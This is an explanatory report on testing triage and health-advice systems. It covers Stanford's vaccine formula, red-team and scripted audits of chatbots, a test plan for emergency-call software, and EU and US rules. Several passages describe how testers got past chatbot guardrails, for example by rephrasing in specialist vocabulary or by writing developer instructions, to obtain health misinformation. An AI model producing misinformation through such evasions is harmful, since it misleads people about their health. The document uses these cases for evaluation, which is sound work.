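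Several rules lowered the residents' scores. The formula gave points to staff aged 65 and over or 25 and under, and most residents are between those ages. Residents also rotate between units, so they had no assigned "location" in the system and got zero points for it, according to an email described in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020). The formula apparently did not account for whether a person was currently seeing patients face to face.

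A simple scripted check would have exposed the result. It could have run the formula on the staff list, sorted the names by score and counted how many people in each job would get a dose before the supply ran out. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist quoted in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020), suggested an even easier check. Stanford could have emailed the tool to its staff, asked them to enter their job, age and level of training, and looked at who scored highest.

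A check at 10,000 doses might have passed the same list that failed badly at 5,000. A department chair told colleagues that the formula did place most residents within the first 10,000 doses, but that the leadership hadn't recognised that almost none would fall in the first wave. If at least 650 of the 1,300 residents were within the first 10,000 doses and were spread evenly, about 325 would have been within the first 5,000.

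Two smaller scripted tests would have helped find the cause. One is to leave the location field blank and check how that affects the score. The other is to enter the same doctor twice, once as working on a COVID-19 ward and once as working from home. If the two scores are equal, the formula ignores actual exposure.

### Would a red team have questioned the formula?

A red team looking for absurd rankings would soon have found a 68-year-old working from home ranked ahead of a 29-year-old working in the emergency department. Whether the team reported this as a failure would depend on what it thought the formula was meant to do. Ross and Brodwin explain that Stanford had to choose between preventing deaths and preventing infections among its staff, and that the formula seems to have favoured preventing deaths. The invented figures below show how much that choice can matter.

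| | Chance of infection | Chance of death if infected | Overall chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor aged 68, working from home | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Resident aged 29, on a COVID-19 ward | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 25,000 |

On these figures, the older doctor should go first if the only aim is to prevent deaths among staff, even after accounting for exposure. But the resident should go first if the aim is to prevent infections, which can also spread to patients and leave wards short of doctors. A team told to check the formula against the first aim could therefore have approved the ranking, and would have needed permission to challenge that aim in order to object.

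The *San Francisco Chronicle* showed the formula to Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy researcher, who thought it gave too much weight to people's risk of becoming seriously ill and too little to their risk of infection, according to GovTech's reprint of the article, *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*. Stanford's chief medical officer, Niraj Sehgal, replied to critics that any choice of weights puts some group further back, and that ranking staff by their contact with COVID-19 patients might be less fair in other ways. He was right that no formula could satisfy everyone, but that doesn't explain why the people who would have objected first had no part in the choice. One resident told The Stanford Daily that residents, senior physicians, programme directors and department chairs had all been left out.

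Another hospital's list could have served as a rough pseudo-oracle, an independent answer to the same problem. The University of California's hospital in San Francisco (UCSF) asked doctors, administrators and ethics experts to set the vaccination order. They put everyone who worked in high-risk areas, including cleaners, in the same priority group. Nurses and medical residents made up just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated there. Such a large difference from Stanford's list doesn't prove that Stanford was wrong, but it would have been a reason to check the list again.

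Finding the fault might not have been enough. The chief residents wrote that Stanford's leaders knew about it on Tuesday, three days before vaccinations began, and went ahead without changing the formula. Sehgal declined to say whether leaders had known. He said the lists were drafts for review that others took to be final, and that corrections began on Thursday. In either case, nobody stopped the list in time. After a protest on Friday, Stanford abandoned the formula and asked departments to name the staff at highest risk. By Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received the vaccine.

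Some hospitals tried out their rationing rules on data before a shortage forced them to apply the rules. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* describes how a team from the University of Miami calculated daily priority scores for patients at two hospitals between May and July 2020. The team wanted to know whether staff could apply a new policy for allocating ventilators, and later used the scores to look for disparities between patients.

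Simulation can also compare sets of rules. *Simulating crisis triage* includes the University of California's 2020 rules, which give patients with lower scores higher priority. Patients with 3 points or fewer come first, followed by those with 4 to 6. A patient with 3 points for organ failure and 2 for another major illness has 5 points, and so is normally in the second group. If that patient is a critical care worker, the rules exempt them from triage for three days, subtract 4 points for the next three days and subtract 2 after that. After the exemption, the worker's score is 1 and later 3, which keeps them in the first group. A simulation can count how many patients lose a ventilator because of such a rule, but people still have to decide whether the rule is fair.

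### Red-team exercises on health information

Similar disputes arise when language models give public health advice, because testers must decide both what is true and what counts as harmful. On 25 October 2023, the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence gave 40 postgraduate students of health and climate science two hours to get misinformation out of Meta's Llama 2 model. According to the Royal Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation*, each student played two of four roles: a "Good Samaritan" who spreads falsehoods by accident, a profiteer, an attention seeker and the organiser of an influence campaign. Scientists helped to write the challenges, which grew harder as the students progressed.

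The students submitted more than 260 responses, most of which contained apparent misinformation. They did better in the three roles that involved deliberate deception or profit than as Good Samaritans. Llama 2 usually refused to repeat well-known falsehoods about COVID-19 or climate change, but specialist vocabulary often got past its guardrails. One student reported that writing "radiative forcing" instead of "climate change" helped. Ordinary requests could also produce failures, as when a student asked about long COVID and the model replied that there was no such thing.

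The 260 responses can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because students were instructed to submit a conversation once the model had produced something misleading, and the total leaves out unsuccessful attempts. Some submissions were also hard to judge. One student asked for a made-up story in which genetically modified mosquitoes cause infertility, including social media posts by the characters, and submitted the posts as disinformation. Someone could spread such posts, but a novelist might make the same request. Staff from the two organisations graded the responses quickly, with a simplified rubric.

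The Royal Society's *Post-graduate science students break Large Language Model guardrails* (2023) suggests that guardrails against common falsehoods could keep the public from producing misinformation at scale. The evidence is thin, since changing the vocabulary defeated some of them. According to TIME, Meta sent an observer and said it would use the findings to strengthen its guardrails.

The organisers mention that grading relied on scientific agreement, a limitation that matters especially in an outbreak. In 2023, scientists largely agreed about COVID-19 and climate change, so graders could tell when an answer was wrong, but they may not be able to early in an epidemic. Suppose officials say on Monday that a new virus spreads mainly by touch, and on Friday that it also spreads through the air. A chatbot that mentions airborne spread on Wednesday would fail a test based on Monday's advice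 but pass one based on Friday's. Testers need to date each expected answer, review it whenever the advice changes, and accept answers that explain the uncertainty.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three larger public exercises that followed in late 2024. The red-team part of NIST's pilot was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. Humane Intelligence then picked a team from the 30 highest scorers to test office software at a security conference. A third exercise, with Singapore's media regulator, tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. None of the three focused on public health, although the pilot's meal planner gave dietary advice. The Singapore exercise is still relevant because health advice has to reach people in many languages and the Royal Society's volunteers were all based in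 the UK.

Exercises devoted to health have been smaller. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare (2025)* describes a workshop in which teams of three to five people, each with clinical and technical members, looked for failures that a well-meaning health worker might encounter. In July 2026 the research organisation NORC reported a test of its assistant for people who care for older adults. NORC's *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026) defines red teaming as the work of "independent evaluators", but all five testers were NORC staff. They included public health researchers and non-technical employees, who may well have noticed things the developers missed, but they were testing their employer's product.

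### Scripted tests of health advice

A scripted test can compare several chatbots on the same questions. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek ten questions on each of five topics, including vaccines and cancer. Two experts judged 124 of the 250 answers (49.6%) problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026). The failure rate is therefore about half or about a fifth, depending on whether somewhat problematic answers count as failures. Each chatbot's result on vaccines is based on only ten answers.

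AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) calls its method red teaming because the researchers worded questions to push chatbots towards misleading answers. Every chatbot got the same questions, however, so the procedure was a scripted test suite. The article says the error rate is probably higher than neutral questions would produce, but also that the test conditions reflect how people really use chatbots. Which claim is closer to the truth depends on the operational profile, meaning the mix of questions users really ask. If chatbots gave problematic answers to 50% of leading questions and 10% of neutral ones, and a fifth of real questions were leading, the rate in use would be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. The researchers tested the free versions available in early 2025, so the figures may not apply to the versions people use in late 2026.

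*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, 2026) reports tests of whether six consumer chatbots would write false health claims on request. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of prompt, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses. These results are compatible with Tiller's audit of five chatbots, including ChatGPT, because a system can refuse to write a fake article about vaccines and still give a worried parent a poor answer. A health agency would have to test for both.

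The result also depends on the tester's access. An earlier study gave the models underlying the chatbots instructions to produce false information, as a developer can when building a product. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed such instructions very consistently, according to Respiratory Therapy's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation*. Passing a test that uses ordinary users' prompts therefore doesn't show that a model is safe from misuse by someone who can write its instructions.

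The Royal Society event tested only Llama 2, so it could not show whether specialist terms also weaken the guardrails of other chatbots. Testers could find out by rewriting every prompt on a fixed list in specialist terms and measuring how often the rewritten prompts get past each chatbot's guardrails.

### Who should decide what counts as failure?

The Royal Society's organisers concluded that scientists make valuable red-team members because they know narrow topics and notice subtle errors. This is plausible, and the vocabulary trick supports it, but the event had no comparison team of non-scientists, so we can't tell from it how much the students' training helped. For a chatbot that gives vaccine advice, a sensible team would include an epidemiologist, a nurse who answers parents' questions every day and someone who understands the software. It would also include people from groups that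 the health service has trouble reaching. They are more likely to know what their neighbours ask, in what words, and which correct answers would be useless to someone without a car or a family doctor.

Some researchers want the public to help decide what the team should look for. Kennedy and colleagues argue that a company's own testers tend to use the company's categories of harm, which may leave out harms that users would name, and that general lists of risks fit local conditions poorly. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, adds that these events invite people to judge only systems that are already built. By then it is usually too late to change a system's purpose. Similarly, the Stanford residents first saw the formula's priorities when the list came out.

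The public can help make the many decisions in a public health test that are not questions of fact, such as whether it is worse for a chatbot to refuse a reasonable question or to answer it badly, how much uncertainty an answer should admit, and which groups the testers should check separately. Scientists can then decide whether a particular statement is true. A vote among testers shouldn't settle that, because some people believe that vaccines cause autism and would count an accurate answer as a failure.

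An exercise open to everyone can still miss the people most affected by bad health advice. Volunteers need free time, an internet connection and an interest in AI, and these people may have none of them. Selecting the highest scorers, as the organisers did for the conference exercise in 2024, favours people who are good at breaking software. An agency that wants to know how its advice could fail recent immigrants or older people living alone will probably have to recruit them directly, pay them for their time and consult them before it builds the system.

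## How can the two methods be combined, and what do the rules require?

A call centre that can afford both methods has to choose their order and decide who may see the test cases. A red team wastes its time if it finds errors that a script would have found with less effort, and a scripted case loses much of its value once the supplier has adjusted the software to pass it. It therefore makes sense to run the scripted tests first, have the red team search for what they leave out, repair the faults and test again on cases the supplier has never seen. Spring and Bawa add that an organisation saves time and money if it treats AI tests as part of its ordinary software testing, because it avoids running parallel processes with similar aims.

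### A plan with a budget

Suppose the centre can pay for 18 tester days and for a panel of three physicians to set the correct priority for 1,400 descriptions. If each physician spends two minutes on each description, the panel needs 140 hours in total. At eight hours a day, the testers need 144 hours, so setting the correct priorities takes about as many working hours as the testers' search.

The centre takes 1,200 descriptions from past calls, of which 600 are emergencies. Before anyone runs the software, it divides them at random into an open set and a secret set, each with 300 emergencies and 300 other calls. The supplier and the red team may see only the open set. The centre will write the other 200 descriptions after the red team has found some failures. The tester days are enough for two teams of three people, each working for three days.

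| Step | What it uses | Result that stops the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Open set | More than 30 of 300 emergencies missed |
| First red team | 9 tester days | A dangerous failure that the supplier can't repair |
| Conversion of findings | 200 new descriptions | None |
| Repair | Open set again, plus half of the new descriptions | Several cases that used to pass now fail |
| Secret rerun | Secret set, plus the other half of the new descriptions | More than 8 of 300 emergencies missed, any emergency given priority 4, more than 12 false alarms in 300 other calls, or fewer than 90 of 100 new descriptions passed |
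| Second red team | 9 tester days | A reproducible priority 4 for an emergency, in words a caller might use |
| Silent trial | Four weeks of live calls | More emergencies missed than by the call-takers |
| Field test | 240 acted calls | Call-takers do worse with the software than without it |
| Monitoring | Reviews for as long as the software is in use | A death or serious injury after a wrong priority, until someone has explained it |

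The limit of eight comes from the requirement that at least 95% of callers in immediate danger get priority 1. Software that misses 5% of emergencies has only about a 3% chance of missing eight or fewer in 300. Software that misses 2% passes about 85% of the time, so the rule sometimes rejects good software. The ban on priority 4 is stricter. Software that gives a 4 to one emergency in 1,000 has a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 300. The centre may accept this strictness because an unnecessary delay does less harm than a death.

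The limit on false alarms depends on how many ambulances there are. At a rate of 12 false alarms in 300 non-emergency calls, or 4%, the software would raise 392 false alarms in 10,000 calls, about twice the number of real emergencies.

### The baseline and the first search

The baseline comes first because it takes the least effort to show that the software isn't ready. If the software misses 40 ordinary emergencies, the supplier should fix those failures before three people spend three days looking for unusual ones. The baseline also gives the centre a score from before any repairs.

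In a hypothetical test, the software misses 12 of the 300 open emergencies and raises six false alarms. The centre gives the red team the open set and the results, so that the team can see which kinds of call the set already covers. The errors may also suggest where to start. If four of the 12 missed emergencies came from people ringing on someone else's behalf, the team could begin with calls of that kind.

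In three days, the team finds five kinds of failure. The software underrates people who play down their symptoms, children who ring for a parent, callers who speak through an interpreter, long descriptions that mention the main symptom last, and an abbreviation that call-takers use for loss of consciousness.

If the software is a language model, the team can mistake chance for a repair unless it has run each failing description several times beforehand. Suppose 100 borderline descriptions each get the wrong priority 20% of the time. Running each once will produce about 20 failures. If the team reruns those 20 on the same software, only about four will fail again, and a supplier who had changed nothing could claim to have fixed 80% of them.

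### From a finding to a family of cases

The centre writes 40 descriptions for each finding to test whether a repair does more than add one trigger phrase. For the man who blamed last night's curry, ten could reword the same facts, ten could keep his tone but describe a stroke or a severe infection, and ten could have a wife or neighbour play down his symptoms. The last ten could describe people who have only indigestion and don't need an ambulance, which would catch a repair that gives everyone priority 1.

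The panel sets the priority for all 40. The supplier gets half of each group of ten descriptions, and the centre keeps the other half secret. If the repaired software passes 96 of the 100 descriptions the supplier was given but only 58 of the 100 secret ones, the supplier has mostly fixed the examples and left the faults in place.

As regression tests, these descriptions can show that an old fault has returned, but not how many unknown faults remain. Each original description is in the suite because the software failed on it, and the software passes later because the supplier worked on that fault, so neither result depends on how many other faults there are.

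The definitions in the European Union's AI Act similarly distinguish "validation data", which help developers evaluate and tune a system, from "testing data", which provide "an independent evaluation" before it goes on sale (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's copy of the amended act). A red-team finding stops being independent in this sense once the supplier uses it to adjust the software.

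Regression tests are still worth running after every update because old faults come back. A programmer may restore an earlier file, or the supplier may replace the software's language model with a newer one that lacks the repair.

### Why found failures distort the failure rate

The software missed 12 of the 300 open emergencies, or 4%. Suppose the centre adds the supplier's half of the new descriptions to this set. That half includes 75 emergencies, and the software misses 60 of them. The failure rate rises to 72 in 375, or 19.2%, although the software has not changed.

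The supplier then repairs the software. It now handles all 75 added emergencies correctly, and the repairs also fix three of the original 12 errors.

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies drawn from past calls | 12 of 300 (4%) | 9 of 300 (3%) |
| The same emergencies plus the red team's | 72 of 375 (19.2%) | 9 of 375 (2.4%) |

The failure rate fell by a factor of eight on the mixed set, but by only a quarter on past calls. The added cases made the mixed set's rate too high before the repair, because the centre chose them to resemble known failures, and too low afterwards, because the supplier had worked on them specifically.

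The centre can avoid this by recording where each case came from and calculating the failure rate only from cases drawn at random from real calls. Giving the added cases less weight is hard because the centre would need to know how often people play down a heart attack and whether the red team's versions are typical.

### Repair and the secret rerun

After the repair, the supplier reruns the open set to check for side effects. The centre then runs the secret set itself. Because neither the supplier nor the red team has seen these cases, the centre can still use the result to estimate how well the software will handle similar calls.

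Each use of the secret set weakens it, even if the supplier learns only whether the software passed. Software that misses 5% of emergencies has about a 3% chance of passing by luck. If the supplier submitted ten such versions and their results were independent, there would be about a 29% chance that at least one passed. After a failed run, the centre should therefore move the secret set into the open one and draw a new set from recent calls. Another 600 descriptions would take the panel 60 hours, so the centre should budget for at least one retry.

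The cases are hard to keep secret if the software runs on the supplier's computers, since the supplier could read whatever the centre sends. The centre could run a copy of the software on its own machines. If that is impossible, it could mix the test descriptions with ordinary traffic and have the supplier agree in the contract not to keep them.

If the software passes, a second red team that hasn't seen the first team's notes spends nine tester days on the repaired version. It may find faults that the first team missed or that the repairs introduced.

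### A trial without effect on decisions

In a silent trial, the software rates live calls, but the call-takers can't see its ratings. The trial exposes the software to conditions the test descriptions may have left out, such as half-finished sentences, two callers reporting the same accident, and a busy Friday night.

At 500 calls a day, four weeks would provide 14,000 calls, including about 280 emergencies. Physicians should review every call on which the software and the call-taker disagreed, without knowing who gave which priority. They should also review some of the calls on which they agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. It would be better to concentrate on calls that got a low priority and were followed by a second call or a hospital admission, because a random sample of 300 isn't enough. If the software and the call-taker agreed on 13,100 calls and the physicians found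 no missed emergency in a random 300 of them, there could still be about 130 in the rest.

A silent trial also raises an ethical problem. If the software recognises a cardiac arrest that the call-taker has missed, someone should find out during the call rather than at the end of the month. A clinician could watch for such disagreements, step in and record each intervention, but those calls would then no longer show what would have happened without the software.

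The trial can't show how call-takers will react once they see the ratings. In the Danish trial of cardiac-arrest alerts, the model recognised more arrests than dispatchers did, but showing dispatchers its alerts made little difference.

### Why people still have to use the system

A large experiment with members of the public shows that a good answer does not always lead to a good decision. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Each participant read up to two of ten invented medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache. For each scenario, they chose one of five actions, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led to their choice.

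Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 responses for each of the four groups.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

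| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

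On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% of cases when they received the whole scenario. Participants often left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms.

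Participants also had trouble recognising the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and the conditions participants chose were correct hardly more often. The models could also be inconsistent. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

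Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. They also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results were only weakly related to those of real people for the choice of action, and unrelated for the conditions.

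This problem affects automated red teaming as well as scripted suites. A program that plays a patient may describe symptoms more completely than a person would, or accept good advice more readily. Even a skilled human red team mainly looks for wrong outputs, so it could miss cases where the user ignores a correct answer.

The study has limits. The participants weren't ill or frightened, and they could reread a scenario that doctors had written. The models alone chose the right action in only 56.3% of cases, so the gap between them and their users was much smaller for actions than for conditions. For Llama 3, the gap for actions was not statistically significant. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would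 benefit.

The call centre's users are trained call-takers, who should be better than the public at asking questions, but the centre still needs a field test to check this. Actors could make 20 calls to each of 12 call-takers, reporting a mix of emergencies and minor complaints. The software's rating would be visible for half of the calls, chosen at random. The centre would score the priority the call-taker finally chose, whatever the software had recommended. With 240 calls, the test could detect a large effect but not a small one. Observers could also check whether call-takers stop asking questions once a rating appears.

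### Monitoring in use

Even a careful field test covers only a few weeks and one version of the software. Once the software is in use, the centre should have physicians review a random sample of calls every month, especially low-priority ones, and record how often call-takers override the rating.

Some checks don't need a physician. If the software normally gives priority 1 to 3.8% of calls, 3,500 calls a week should produce about 133. The number would rarely fall below 99 or rise above 167 by chance. A week outside that range could mean a flu outbreak, a change in how call-takers type or a faulty update, so someone should find out the cause.

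The centre should also decide in advance which tests each kind of change requires. A new trigger phrase might need only the open set and the regression tests. If the centre replaces the software's language model, it should repeat the whole sequence, with a new secret set and a red team, because the earlier results came from a different system.

### What European law requires

The AI Act imposes its strictest testing duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical help, prioritize those dispatches, or triage emergency patients. The call-priority software would therefore be high-risk if it counts as an AI system. Under the definition that Osborne Clarke reproduces, an AI system infers from its input how to generate an output. A statistical model or a language model clearly does this, but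 a list of trigger phrases that officials wrote by hand probably doesn't.

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market or into service. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. This describes the scoring of a scripted suite, although the article doesn't use that term. The article sets no thresholds, so a provider could choose an easy one but would have to defend it as appropriate. Testing in real-world conditions is optional.

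Article 9 requires providers to evaluate the risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and to consider the effects on children and other vulnerable groups, but it doesn't mention red teaming or adversarial testing. A red team would be a good way to look for such risks, but a provider could also meet with experts and list them. The act has separate cybersecurity requirements in Article 15.

*Article 55* applies to a different group of companies, the providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose failures could affect public health, safety or society on a large scale. Since 2 August 2025, their providers have had to evaluate them with standardised protocols and to conduct and document adversarial testing. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, the testers may be internal or independent,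 although Spring and Bawa's definition of red teaming would exclude internal testers.

A supplier that builds call-priority software on such a model can't rely on the developer's testing. The developer has to look for systemic risks, but has no reason to check whether the model underrates the urgency of a call from a man who thinks his chest pain is indigestion.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the changes took effect on 27 July 2026 and warns companies not to treat them as a general pause.

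Systems already in use get more time. If a private ambulance company starts using the software in November 2027, the duties apply only once the design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, the provider and the authority must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

A supplier might also have to follow the act's rules during the silent trial. The act generally exempts testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It defines a real-world testing plan as a document that sets out the aims, methods, location, population, duration and monitoring of such a test. Writing one would be sensible whether or not the act applies.

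### What US federal agencies must do

The United States has no equivalent law for emergency-call software, but federal agencies must follow rules from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) describes two memoranda, one from the Biden administration and one from the Trump administration, that set minimum practices agencies must have in place before they use AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Trump administration's memorandum, M-25-21, replaced the earlier one in 2025. It has similar elements but leaves more to the agencies' discretion.

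M-25-21 applies its minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that safety-critical functions of emergency services and patient diagnosis or risk assessment are high-impact. A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. Software that follows only human-written rules doesn't count as AI under the memorandum, so a formula like Stanford's would be exempt even at a federal hospital. The memorandum also doesn't bind the cities and counties that run most American emergency call centres.

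Before an agency uses a high-impact system, it must test the system in a way that reflects the results it expects in practice. It must also complete an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it and have people review it periodically. An agency that can't meet the requirements must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Small, temporary pilots are exempt under certain conditions.

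The memorandum's minimum practices don't specify a scripted suite or a red team. It lists deliberate manipulation of AI as a source of risk, but an agency could meet the testing requirement without testing for manipulation. It also suggests observing users as they work with the system as one way to collect public feedback. This is a form of field testing, but the memorandum doesn't require it.

| Rule | Scripted tests | Red teaming | When it applies |
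|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 9, for high-risk systems | Described but not named: metrics and thresholds set beforehand | Not named | From 2 December 2027 for emergency calls, dispatch and triage |
| EU, Article 55, for the most capable general-purpose models | Described as evaluation with standardised protocols | Named as adversarial testing | Since 2 August 2025 |
| US, M-25-21, for high-impact AI in federal agencies | Not named, though testing before use is mandatory | Not named | Issued in 2025, with 365 days for agencies to document the practices |

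Under M-25-21, an agency without access to a system's code, model or data may query the system and observe its outputs, or give evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back. The second option shows the vendor the test, so it conflicts with the use of secret cases. The memorandum's section on buying AI tells agencies to make sure that vendors don't train their systems on test data, but an agency can't easily check this after handing the data over. An agency that can query the system itself should do so and give the vendor only cases it no longer needs to keep secret.
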